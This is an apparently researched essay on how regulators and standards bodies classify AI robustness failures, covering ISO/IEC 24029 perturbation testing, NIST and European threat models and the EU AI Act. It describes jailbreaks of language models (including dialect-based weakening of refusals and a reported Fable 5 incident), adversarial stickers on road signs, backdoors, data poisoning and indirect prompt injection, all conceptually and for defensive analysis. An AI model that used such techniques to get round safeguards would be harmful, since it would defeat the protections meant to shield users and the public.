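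If the 198,000 attempts had been independent and alike, the lack of any success would put the success rate below about 0.0015% with 95% confidence. But attackers learn from failed attempts and invent new methods, and the institute developed a much stronger one in February 2026. A long record of failed attacks is therefore weak evidence about new methods, even though it is good evidence about those already tried.

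Newer models don't always improve on every measure. In a system card from September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also reported that a related model, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, though it did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. A regulator would want separate results for how rare the worst jailbreaks are and how often a model gives ordinary bad answers.

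### Security breach, generalisation failure or misuse?

The question became urgent in June 2026, when the US government received reports that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken Fable 5. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public until it could be redeployed. Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak, while officials stressed that a trusted partner had reported it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another claim from that month, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak.

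The government's response treated the jailbreak as a security breach. There is a good case for this. Attackers adapt, share techniques and look for the weakest point, and developers respond as they would to a software flaw, with private reports, severity scores and urgent fixes. But a jailbreak may involve no intrusion, because the model answers a user with a valid account through the normal interface. A security team looking for intruders would have no reason to examine a long conversation with someone in distress.

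Calling a jailbreak a generalisation failure explains much more of the undirected evidence. It explains why an unfamiliar dialect can weaken refusals whatever the speaker's intent, and it suggests a remedy that helps all users by widening safety training and testing it across languages, phrasings and conversation lengths. It explains competing objectives less well, since a model may still follow an instruction instead of refusing, even after safety training on many similar requests. It could also mislead testers into reporting an average over ordinary requests, even though a determined user will keep trying until a request works.

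If a jailbreak is treated as misuse, the harm comes from what a person does with a capable tool. This suits dual-use requests, where the same answer helps a professional secure a network and a criminal break into one. Vassilev and colleagues have a separate category for misuse. In such cases, identity checks and account bans may do more good than further training. But the classification doesn't fit the person in distress or the company whose harmless fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, because neither has misused anything.

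Treating a jailbreak as a failure to generalise is probably the best starting point for finding its cause, but the same jailbreak can also be misuse and a security problem. Suppose a criminal gets a harmful answer by writing in a dialect that the safety training didn't cover. The criminal has misused the model and exploited a security weakness, and the model has failed to generalise. If the developer records the case only as misuse and closes the account, the weakness will remain for the next person who writes in that dialect.

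## Classifying by type of perturbation

A regulator could record only what kind of input the model failed to handle. It would then not have to argue over whether a jailbreak is misuse or a security breach, and it could file the taxi's misread stop sign under "sticker" or "fog" without asking who was responsible. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks largely takes this approach. The series includes an overview of the general workflow (ISO/IEC, 2021), a part on proof (ISO/IEC, 2023) and a draft Part 3 on statistical testing.

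### The procedure

A manufacturer first describes the intended domain by setting limits on its attributes. ISO/IEC (2023) gives the example of a face detection system, which might need faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible. For the taxi's camera, the domain might include daylight, fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, and signs that are at least 40 pixels high and lean by up to 20 degrees.

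Next, the manufacturer lists the perturbations. ISO's draft describes two ways to find them. Engineers can break the domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions, and work out what could vary in each. They can also collect failures from the field and look for kinds of perturbation that nobody had listed.

The manufacturer then states how the system should respond. The series offers four properties for this.

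| Property | What it concerns | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same | The camera still reads "stop" as fog thickens |
| Sensitivity | How far the output moves | The estimated distance to the sign changes by less than half a metre |
| Relevance | Which parts of the input influence the output most | The pixels of the sign matter more than those of the hedge |
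| Reachability | Which situations the system can get into over time | The taxi never enters the junction without stopping |

A camera system that labels every photograph "stop" is stable but useless, and ISO/IEC acknowledges in its 2021 overview that a stable system can fail to be robust. Checking relevance could expose a model that relies on hedges in the photographs, although experts may disagree about which pixels ought to matter. ISO/IEC suggests that they could settle such disputes by voting. The overview's definition of sensitivity seems to contain a slip. It refers to how much the output varies, but a note below it describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input changes in an informative way.

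ISO's draft also requires the manufacturer to choose a threshold before the assessment and justify it. If a project begins without a threshold, the developers can set one later, taking into account a baseline evaluation of the system. A company could therefore find that its camera loses seven percentage points of accuracy in fog and then set the limit at eight. It would have to justify that limit in writing, but the draft gives no figures to compare it with.

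Finally, the manufacturer tests or proves the property and records the result. Under the draft, the records must cover the intended domain, the kind of robustness and the choice of test data. After release, the manufacturer must repeat the assessment on fresh data at regular intervals that depend on the risk. If a system keeps learning, the manufacturer must test each update on the new data and the previous data. If "previous" means last month's data, the attacker who raises pressure readings a little each month could pass every check.

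### What a proof covers

A test samples a perturbation set, whereas a proof covers all of it. The method treats the trained network as a fixed formula and checks whether a statement is true:

> for every δ in Δ, h(x + δ) = y

According to ISO/IEC, the attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A toy network with only two inputs, the brightness readings a and b, can produce all three. It answers "stop" when its score is above zero:

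> score = max(0, a − b) − max(0, a + b − 1)

If a photograph has a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, its score is 0.4. *Abstract interpretation*, one of the methods in the 2023 standard, can pass ranges of values through the formula instead of single numbers.

| Allowed change to each reading | First term | Second term | Possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Proof |
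| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | Inconclusive |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.9 | Inconclusive until a search finds a counterexample |

For changes of up to 0.25, a search could find that a = 0.7 and b = 0.55 give a score of −0.1, which is a real failure. For changes of up to 0.1, the network is safe because its lowest possible score is 0.2. The range method can't show this because it combines the lowest first term with the highest second term, although no single input produces both. A solver can determine whether the network is safe by checking each combination of zero and positive terms. Two terms give at most four combinations, but a network with 1,000 such terms could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. ISO/IEC accepts that formal methods may not work well on large networks.

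The statement does not specify what causes δ. A proof for changes of up to 0.05 therefore applies whether the change comes from an attacker, a passing cloud or a faulty cable. Having a copy of the model does not help an attacker, because there are no errors to find within that limit. The 2023 standard accordingly groups together conditions that change "naturally or adversarially".

The guarantee usually covers only variations of a particular photograph. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that a network still recognises a car in one image after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. That proof doesn't extend to other images. If a company proves the property for 9,700 of 10,000 photographs, it has a guarantee for each of those 9,700, but only a statistical estimate of how often the property holds for new photographs. Proofs about all inputs are more practical when each input has a meaning of its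 own, as in software that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They are harder for images because nobody can easily specify which combinations of pixels make a valid street scene.

### Attacks and shifts in the draft of Part 3

The December 2025 draft of Part 3 divides robustness into in-domain and out-of-domain. Some of its wording should change, and it still may before publication. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to a listing of the ISO project, but the text was still a draft in September.

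The draft places adversarial robustness in-domain but lists "small changes in pixels intensity due to natural effects" under distribution shift. Suppose the brightness of one pixel in a photograph changes from 120 to 124. The change is in-domain if an attacker made it, but distribution shift if thin cloud did. The altered image is identical in both cases, so a method meant to classify by perturbation has to use the cause to distinguish them.

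Other passages make the boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain data less clear. ISO's draft counts data with different proportions as out-of-domain, as with the speech recogniser whose users are 80% male. Yet it defines distribution-shift robustness in a clause headed "In-domain robustness assessment". It also gives adversarial testing as an example of measuring a drop in performance. The rule for judging such drops compares performance on in-domain and out-of-domain data, so the adversarial examples would have to be the out-of-domain data.

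The label can change the result because the draft associates different tests with the two classes. It describes performance drops as especially useful for out-of-domain robustness, and the share of failed test cases for in-domain properties such as stability. Suppose an ageing lens brightens every photograph by four steps, and the camera's score on 100 signs falls from 97 to 92. Six right answers become wrong, one wrong answer becomes right, and another wrong answer changes to a different wrong one. Performance drops by five percentage points, but a stability test counts all eight changed answers. If the limits are six percentage points and six changed answers, the camera passes as an out-of-domain case and fails as an in-domain one.

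The overlap is defensible. A slight alteration leaves a photograph within the limits on size, light and angle, so it makes sense to call the alteration in-domain. A distribution shift, by contrast, describes a whole collection, which can shift even if every picture is within those limits. The draft could therefore keep both labels, but it would need a rule for which tests apply when a change fits both.

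The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. It suggests computing how often a system misclassifies inputs under "a fixed maximum input perturbation" and names some ways to create the perturbations. It doesn't specify a perturbation size, a number of attempts or a passing score. Both sentences use "can", which marks a possibility in ISO's drafting language, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The draft devotes more space to ways of splitting a data set for cross-validation.

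Two of the named methods also differ greatly in strength. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single gradient step, while projected gradient descent takes many smaller ones. A company could run only the single-step attack and report a low misclassification rate. Ford's group re-examined published defences and found that a model can appear safe because the search was too weak.

### The case for ignoring the cause

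Despite these faults, classifying by perturbation works well for approving new products. When a regulator examines a camera before it goes on sale, nobody has attacked it yet, so there is no intent to investigate. The regulator can still test whether the camera reads a stop sign with a postcard-sized sticker on it, and the same test applies whether an attacker, a teenager or a skate shop put the sticker there.

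The tests are also repeatable. Two laboratories using the same model, photographs and settings should get the same score, or nearly the same if the test involves chance. They could not expect to agree as closely about a stranger's motives. Some tests don't need labelled data. For example, ISO's draft describes adding random web addresses to social media posts and checking whether a language system's output changes.

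The draft's *minimal pairs*, each a normal input and an abnormal one that differ only in the feature under test, make it easier to find what caused an error. For example, pasting the same bird onto water and onto land can detect a shortcut based on the background, provided someone has listed backgrounds as a feature to test. If a company can also prove that a property holds for a whole perturbation set, the regulator gets a guarantee that no investigation of attackers could provide.

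### Where the method falls short

Tests based on fixed perturbation sizes or lists of perturbations can miss attacks. A test at 8 brightness steps reveals little about robustness at 9, and an attacker has no reason to stop at 8. A limit on pixel changes also works poorly for stickers. Lists can miss combinations. The draft requires testing each perturbation separately where possible, as well as "meaningful combinations". The 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, each at five levels of severity, give 2,625 possible pairs and 56,875 possible triples. Someone has to decide which are meaningful, and they might well leave out fog with a steep upward camera angle, the only combination the taxi fraudster needs.

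Manufacturers also define the domain themselves. If the taxi company leaves thick fog out of its description, a failure in thick fog counts as out-of-domain. Customers may still learn something useful from a test in fog, but the company can reply that it never intended the camera to work in those conditions.

A threshold on performance drop limits the difference between two averages, so a system can meet it while always failing on some group of inputs. The threshold can also favor a less accurate system. A camera whose accuracy falls from 60% to 59% in fog has a smaller drop than one that falls from 98% to 90%, although the second is still much more accurate in fog. The draft partly addresses the problem of hidden groups by requiring results for each part of the domain, but the manufacturer chooses the parts.

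Testers can estimate the probability of a rare failure with *multi-level splitting*, which the draft mentions, by breaking the path to the failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million and is the last of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. With 1,000 samples at each step, testers could estimate the probability from about 6,000 samples, while random testing would need millions to find even a few failures. The estimate applies only to random changes, not to changes an attacker searches for.

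Another measure in the draft treats low *entropy* as a sign of robustness. Entropy is low when a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. The model that confidently classified a banana beside a patch as a toaster would therefore have scored very well, even though it was wrong.

**Changes that no list anticipates.** Nobody could have included the toaster patch in a test before somebody thought of it. Many jailbreaks don't fit the procedure either, since the model may not misclassify anything. Engineers can add a new perturbation to the list after a failure in the field, as the draft recommends, but the list will always lag behind. The 2021 ISO/IEC overview says that, in testing generally, inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee a system's performance.

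### Stating the claim more precisely

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) offer a way to resolve the confusion over the pixel by defining robustness as a relation with four parts. The *target* is what should stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes to the modifier, which is narrower than ISO's intended domain, and the *tolerance* is how much the target may change. Their scheme gives two separate claims for the brighter photographs.

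| | Claim about an attack | Claim about an ageing lens |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The answer for each photograph | The share of all signs read correctly |
| Modifier | The pixels of that photograph | The distribution of photographs |
| Domain | Any change of up to 8 steps per pixel | Uniform brightening of up to 8 steps |
| Tolerance | No change in the answer | A drop of at most two percentage points |

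A change of four steps falls within both domains, and the camera can satisfy one claim and fail the other without contradiction. The tester no longer has to decide whether the change is adversarial or natural. The scheme can also describe data poisoning, with the training data as the modifier.

Stating a claim precisely lets a company choose accuracy on the worst group as its target instead of average accuracy. It also lets a regulator see and question an arbitrary limit of 8 steps. But it does not provide a better limit, and a precise claim can still leave out the change that matters most.

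### Fitting the list to the use

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the choice of perturbations depends on the use case, the data and the model, and that the ISO/IEC 24029 series is too generic because it treats all neural networks alike. Writing shortly before the draft of Part 3 appeared, they doubted that another document could cover every context. The draft supports their doubt, since it leaves the choice of perturbations and thresholds to each manufacturer.

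A comparison of two systems that detect disease in images illustrates how much context matters. Researchers tested the first, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Researchers trained the second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on images from the United States. Both studies measured how well the system separated sick patients from healthy ones before and after the images changed, but otherwise the tests had little in common.

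The comparison shows that similar systems can receive very different tests, but it is weaker evidence that they need different tests. The kidney researchers trained on one collection and tested on another from Aachen, so their system faced a change of source as well as attacks. The tuberculosis system could face fraud, such as a pasted hospital mark. A regulator who assigned one class of perturbation to each product would miss these risks.

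Tamponi and colleagues propose a list of perturbations for each field, covering their causes and possible remedies. European standards bodies would maintain a shared collection of tests and good practice, to which companies could add their own methods and experiences. This is the most direct solution to the problem of fixed lists. If one carmaker reported a new kind of sticker, the others could test for it without waiting years for a revised standard. However, someone would still be harmed before the first report, and companies may hesitate to publish weaknesses that competitors or attackers could use. The proposal also does little about averaging, because results for the right perturbations can still be combined into a single overall score.

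### Auditing what the tests leave out

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest set of fixes. It derives 43 requirements for what auditors should check from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records. When 128 practitioners rated each requirement, they agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings.

Several of the requirements address the weaknesses directly:

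- Auditors should identify subgroups in the data that could affect the credibility of the results, which makes it harder for an average to hide a failing group.
- They should use more than one kind of test where a single method is not enough, so a company could not rely on one weak attack.
- The scope of an audit should include "justified exclusions", so the company has to state what it did not test and why.
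- Auditors should reassess a system when its data, users, model or conditions change, or when new attacks appear.

The requirement on exclusions is perhaps the most useful response to unanticipated changes. A company may still fail to think of the toaster patch, but it cannot treat stickers as passed just because the report doesn't mention them. Two respondents suggested a further requirement, which brought the total to 44. Under it, auditors must identify the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, and explain how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. This would matter for a company that builds a product on someone else's language model and cannot inspect the model's training data.

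The ratings are weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people, whom they found partly by searching for terms such as "AI robustness", and 143 replied. People who work on robustness and volunteer for a survey about auditing it are likely to favour more thorough audits. Agreement that a check is desirable doesn't show that it finds faults, and nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. The ratings also don't establish which of the 44 requirements an auditor with a small budget should drop.

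Suppose the taxi company writes in its audit report that it did not test stickers because they are rare. A regulator can then challenge the exclusion. To decide whether it is justified, the regulator would need to know how many stickers are on the city's signs, but also who might want to put one there, whether they could practise on a copy of the model, and how many attempts they would get.

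## Classifying by threat model

Engineers start a threat model with the person who might put a sticker on the sign. They then test for whatever this attacker might try, such as a sticker, a bag over the sign or false labels in the training data.

### The parts of a threat model

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by threat model. They first separate predictive systems, such as a sign reader, from generative ones, such as a chatbot, and then describe each attack under four headings.

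- The *stage of learning* is when the attack takes place. During training, an attacker might alter data, labels or code. Once the system is in use, an attacker can change its inputs or send it queries.
- The *goal* is the property that the attacker wants to damage. Attacks on availability make a system slow or unusable for other people, attacks on integrity make it produce outputs that suit the attacker, and attacks on privacy extract information about the model or its training data. Generative systems have a fourth category, misuse, for attempts to get round the owner's restrictions. Jailbreaks belong there.
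- *Capabilities* are what the attacker controls, such as some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. With generative systems, an attacker may also control web pages or documents that the model will read, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.
- *Knowledge* ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, to *black-box*, where the attacker knows little or nothing. *Gray-box* covers the cases in between.

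A threat model for the sign reader could look like this if the fraudster used a sticker instead of fog.

| Part | Entry for the fraudster |
|---|---|
| System | Predictive: the model that reads road signs for a driverless taxi |
| Stage | Deployment; the fraudster cannot reach the training data |
| Goal | Integrity: one taxi reads one stop sign as a 45 mph limit |
| Capabilities | Can put a postcard-sized sticker on the sign and send unlimited queries to a copy of the model at home; cannot alter the taxi's video or software |
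| Knowledge | Gray-box: knows the sign reader's parameters but not its training data or the taxi's other software |
| Limits | Has $300 and two weekends, and must leave a sign that passers-by would not report |

NIST's four headings don't include the limits in the last row, although these largely determine which attacks are worth trying. The attacker's access to the model also matters. Without a copy of it, the fraudster would have to design the sticker using public models, and such stickers rarely worked on the commercial cars that Wang's group tested. But black-box attackers are not always weak, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. The fraudster could send that many to a copy at home in minutes.

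New attacks can also fail to fit the existing categories. The NIST report describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs. But in the later experiment by Hu's group, the attacker would need to control only the training data, because a company's own employees could set off the backdoor by accident.

### The draft European standard

The European draft prEN 18282, listed for publication in January 2027, includes a threat model as part of a longer procedure. The steps below follow the order of its clauses, with examples of what the taxi company might write.

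| Step | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | The taxis use public roads, where anyone can reach a sign |
| Vulnerabilities | A small, high-contrast pattern can change the sign reader's answer |
| Threats | Someone puts such a pattern on a stop sign |
| Risks | The attack is unlikely, but a crash could kill someone |
| Measures | Train the model on stickered signs; slow down if the camera disagrees with a map of known stop signs |
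| Tests | Testers who know the model design stickers against it |

The CEN-CENELEC draft groups the measures under data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with a separate heading for generative AI. It covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the first five. The section on adversarial testing has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

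The procedure is organised around threats, but some of its definitions depend on the type of perturbation. The draft's definition of an adversarial example requires a small perturbation but no attacker, so a stop sign in light mist could qualify. A separate term, *model evasion*, requires an attacker but sets no limit on the size of the change, so it could cover an attacker's sticker that is too large to count as an adversarial example. The draft puts both terms under one heading for measures. To apply the definition of an adversarial example, the company has to decide what counts as "small" and which input counts as typical, much as it would under the ISO/IEC 24029 procedure.

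Model flaws are even harder to place. A model flaw is defined as a weakness that someone exploits, but a note says that such flaws "exist independently of external attacks". A sign reader's reliance on hedges therefore counts as a flaw under the note as soon as training ends, but under the definition only once someone exploits it. The definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't mention an attacker. It covers events that compromise a system's integrity, which the draft defines as "accuracy and completeness". Read literally, that could include fog that makes the taxi misread a sign, although the draft elsewhere limits cybersecurity to protection against malicious third parties.

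Testers need to recognise adversarial examples before any attack has happened, which is a practical reason to define them without mentioning an attacker. But a company that follows the draft will then find failures that could equally occur by accident, and some of its measures will help with both attacks and accidents. The map of known stop signs, for example, is useful whether a sticker or fog has confused the camera.

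### Testing what attackers would really do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued for starting with the attacker. They found well over fifty defence papers that used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow those rules. They also distinguished five kinds of attacker by what each is free to submit.

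| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, which viewers will watch even if it is badly cropped |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, which still has to deliver its advertisement |
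| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues also question the stop sign attack. An attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light, whereas a subtle sticker takes expertise to design and may not fool the car. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway, and a defence against faint pixel changes would do little for safety.

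To show how narrow such defences can be, the researchers attacked a leading defence for handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to break it with small pixel changes. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left the digits readable. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six queries.

An attacker can submit ordinary, unmodified inputs and hope that the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*. If a defence against pixel changes raises the error rate on ordinary images from 5% to 15%, the chance of at least one error in ten independent tries rises from 40% to 80%, so the defended model is more vulnerable to this attack.

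Evidence from real attacks also suggests that simple methods are common. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined phishing pages from July 2022 that a commercial detector could not classify confidently. The researchers' slides give the total as about 9,000, whereas Vassilev and colleagues cite 4,600. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Some of the others had been made with old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used a gradient search.

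The result is hard to classify because criminals made the pages, but most of the failures came from distribution shift. A regulator would need to record both the shift, because the model needs newer training data, and the attacker, because criminals will keep changing their pages.

The sample also can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, because it consisted of pages the detector was unsure about, and a fully successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no gradient attacks, but they acknowledge that attackers may use them without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders can't normally see the model or query it.

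### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the attacker's costs, because an attacker will usually choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers often count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and finished earliest. Of 88 security papers from 2019 to 2021 on attacks against machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

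Defences have costs too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. A share p of inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

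> p · (A − z) · cₐ > (1 − p) · z · cₙ

The left side is the damage from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the damage from the additional ordinary errors it makes. Suppose robust training would lower the sign reader's accuracy from 98% to 96%, and the fleet reads five million signs a day. If all errors do equal damage, the robust model is better only if more than about 100,000 readings a day are attacks. If an attack does 1,000 times as much damage, because the attacker picks the most dangerous junction, the threshold falls to about 100. A single sticker at a junction that 100 taxis pass every day could reach that number.

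Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models and can often manage the risk better by changing the system around the model. That seems reasonable for a program that sorts internal documents. Whether the taxi needs a robust model depends heavily on p and cₐ, and nobody has good figures for either.

### Intentional and unintentional failures

A scheme based on threat models also needs a place for failures that involve no attacker, such as those caused by fog or ageing lenses. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 intentional failures and six unintentional ones. The intentional failures include altered inputs, poisoned data, physical adversarial objects and backdoors. The unintentional ones include distribution shift, common disturbances such as fog or tilting, testing under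 unrealistic conditions, and "natural adversarial examples". *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also lists distribution shift and natural adversarial examples as unintentional.

The division helps a company decide who should respond. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that it led Microsoft to have engineers write a threat model before they deploy a machine learning system, and to give security staff a standard way to classify weaknesses.

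Some failures, however, fit both lists. Siva Kumar and colleagues treat a stop sign knocked down by the wind as an example of unrealistic testing, and therefore as an unintentional failure. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who discuss a knocked-over sign as an attack. Natural adversarial examples raise the same problem, because an attacker could search for them just as the ImageNet-A team did, and the same photograph would then count as an intentional failure.

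Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that seven of the 11 attacks on the intentional list don't violate the usual technical limits on access. Twitter users, for example, corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it, because it learned from its conversations.

### Objections to threat models

A threat model describes an attacker's goals and knowledge, so most of it would be blank for a failure caused by a worn lens. Vassilev and colleagues accept this limit in their NIST taxonomy, which excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. A regulator could enter "no attacker", but would then need to know how often such wear occurs, and the taxonomy has no heading for that.

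Intent is also often impossible to establish after an incident, which matters more in incident reports than before a product goes on sale. If a form offers only "attack" and "accident", companies will have to guess, and some will probably choose whichever answer causes them less trouble. Allowing "unknown" would make the records more reliable.

Attackers' capabilities also change, which is a more serious difficulty. An attacker can design a sticker for a carmaker's model after its release, so a list of past attacks is a poor guide to the next one. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research group defeated 13 existing defences. The draft European standard has a heading for events that should trigger new tests. A newly published attack would be a sensible trigger, although the cars would remain exposed until the carmaker had tested and fixed the model.

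Providers can also make the test easier by assuming a weak attacker, such as one who has no copy of the model and can make at most ten queries. The usual terms don't prevent this, because their meanings vary. Apruzzese and colleagues found that some papers give a "white-box" attacker the training data while others withhold it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compares the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI, because the two often differ.

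Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well as one with less, since the extra knowledge can be ignored. If a company reports that its model resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones, its white-box test was too weak. A regulator could use this to check companies' tests, and could also set a minimum attacker strength for each type of product.

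Experts disagree about how strong that attacker should be. Vassilev and colleagues want developers to test defences against strong attackers who adapt to them, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A company could report results for both kinds of attacker and state each attacker's budget. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit budgets of this kind for attackers who alter website features to avoid detection.

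### Listing every source of change

A broader fix would replace the attacker with a list of everything that might change the inputs or the training data. The table shows what such a *source model* might look like.

| Source | What determines the change | Does the source respond to a fix? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Weather, wear and chance | No | Average over measured conditions, plus a search for rare dangerous ones |
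| Ordinary users | Their habits and needs | Sometimes, as when they reword a refused request | Samples of real use, with repeated attempts |
| Bystanders, such as an advertiser | Aims unrelated to the model | Rarely | Common stickers, posters and signs |
| The provider's own process | Labelling errors, retraining and updates | Only if the provider changes its process | Results for each group before and after every update |
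| Attackers | A deliberate search for errors | Yes | Worst-case search within a stated budget |

The basic idea is old. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces Neumann's 1994 list of what can go wrong with computers in general, which includes design flaws, programming bugs, users' mistakes, wilful misuse, equipment faults and natural causes. The list is close to the source model but doesn't describe what each source knows or can do.

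Recent work mostly treats AI safety and AI security separately. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes a narrow meaning of AI cybersecurity, which covers only attacks, from a broad one that includes data quality, accuracy and robustness. It warns that standards bodies may deal with attacks and these broader concerns separately, even though the same safeguards often serve both. For example, checks on training data should look for both deliberate poisoning and accidental mislabelling, such as a dog labelled as a wolf.

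*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a presentation on the NIST work, divides AI risks into "inherent" and "adversarial". The inherent category contains errors and hallucinations, but also security flaws in the computers that run the model. A criminal who broke into those computers would be exploiting an inherent risk, so the two categories don't separate accidents from attacks. The 2026 audit requirements from Owotogbe's group are closer to a source model in one respect, because both ordinary changes and new attacks trigger a reassessment.

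A source model would have to allow more than one source per failure. In the fraud example, the fog is natural, but the fraudster chooses the morning and the junction. In the backdoor experiment by Hu's group, an attacker plants the behaviour and an innocent employee triggers it. A form could record both cases if it had separate entries for what produced the change and who, if anyone, selected it, and allowed "unknown" for either.

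The company would still need a list of perturbations for each source, because naming "nature" as the source doesn't determine how much fog to test. It would also need to estimate how often each source causes problems. Weather records can help with fog, and a survey of the city's signs can help with advertisers' stickers. No similar record exists for attackers, and the number of attacks could jump the day after someone posts a working sticker design online.

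## What the law attaches to each label

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act divides a company's duties partly by whether a person was behind a failure, although an incident form can allow "unknown" as the answer to that question. Paragraph 4 covers robustness and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. The model that detects pneumonia partly from hospital A's mark on an X-ray would have to satisfy both if it were part of a high-risk medical device.

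### The two paragraphs

Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within a system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also eliminate the risk of feedback loops from biased outputs, or reduce it as far as possible.

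Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws.

If hospital A starts screening healthy people and the model begins to raise false alarms, paragraph 4 applies. If someone pastes hospital A's mark onto a healthy person's X-ray to support an insurance claim, paragraph 5 applies. Suppose instead that a claimant has five genuine X-rays, taken in slightly different positions, and submits the only one the model flags. Nobody designed that image to cause a mistake, so it doesn't quite match paragraph 5's description of an adversarial example. It probably still falls under paragraph 5, because the claimant is exploiting a vulnerability and the paragraph's list of attacks is not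 exhaustive.

Nothing in Article 15 prevents both paragraphs from applying to the same case. The model relied on the mark before any fraudster noticed, so a regulator could treat pasting the mark as an attack and the model's reliance on it as a robustness failure.

### What changes with the label

Nolte and colleagues compare the wording of the two paragraphs and the legal routes attached to them. The table lists the differences they identify, along with others from the text of the article.

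| | Robustness (paragraph 4) | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" |
| Measures | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| Remedies mentioned | Backups, fail-safe plans, control of feedback loops | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
| Benchmarks | The Commission must encourage them | Not mentioned by name |
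| Help from a cybersecurity certificate | No | Yes, for the requirements it covers |

"As resilient as possible" could be a stricter duty than the one in paragraph 5, or a weaker one. A developer can nearly always collect X-rays from one more hospital, so read literally, the duty would never end. But the phrase could also excuse whatever a developer finds impossible, and paragraph 5 contains no such excuse. Other parts of the article make the two duties more alike. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of both, and paragraph 5 requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. A company still can't tell from either phrase whether losing two percentage points of accuracy at a new hospital is acceptable.

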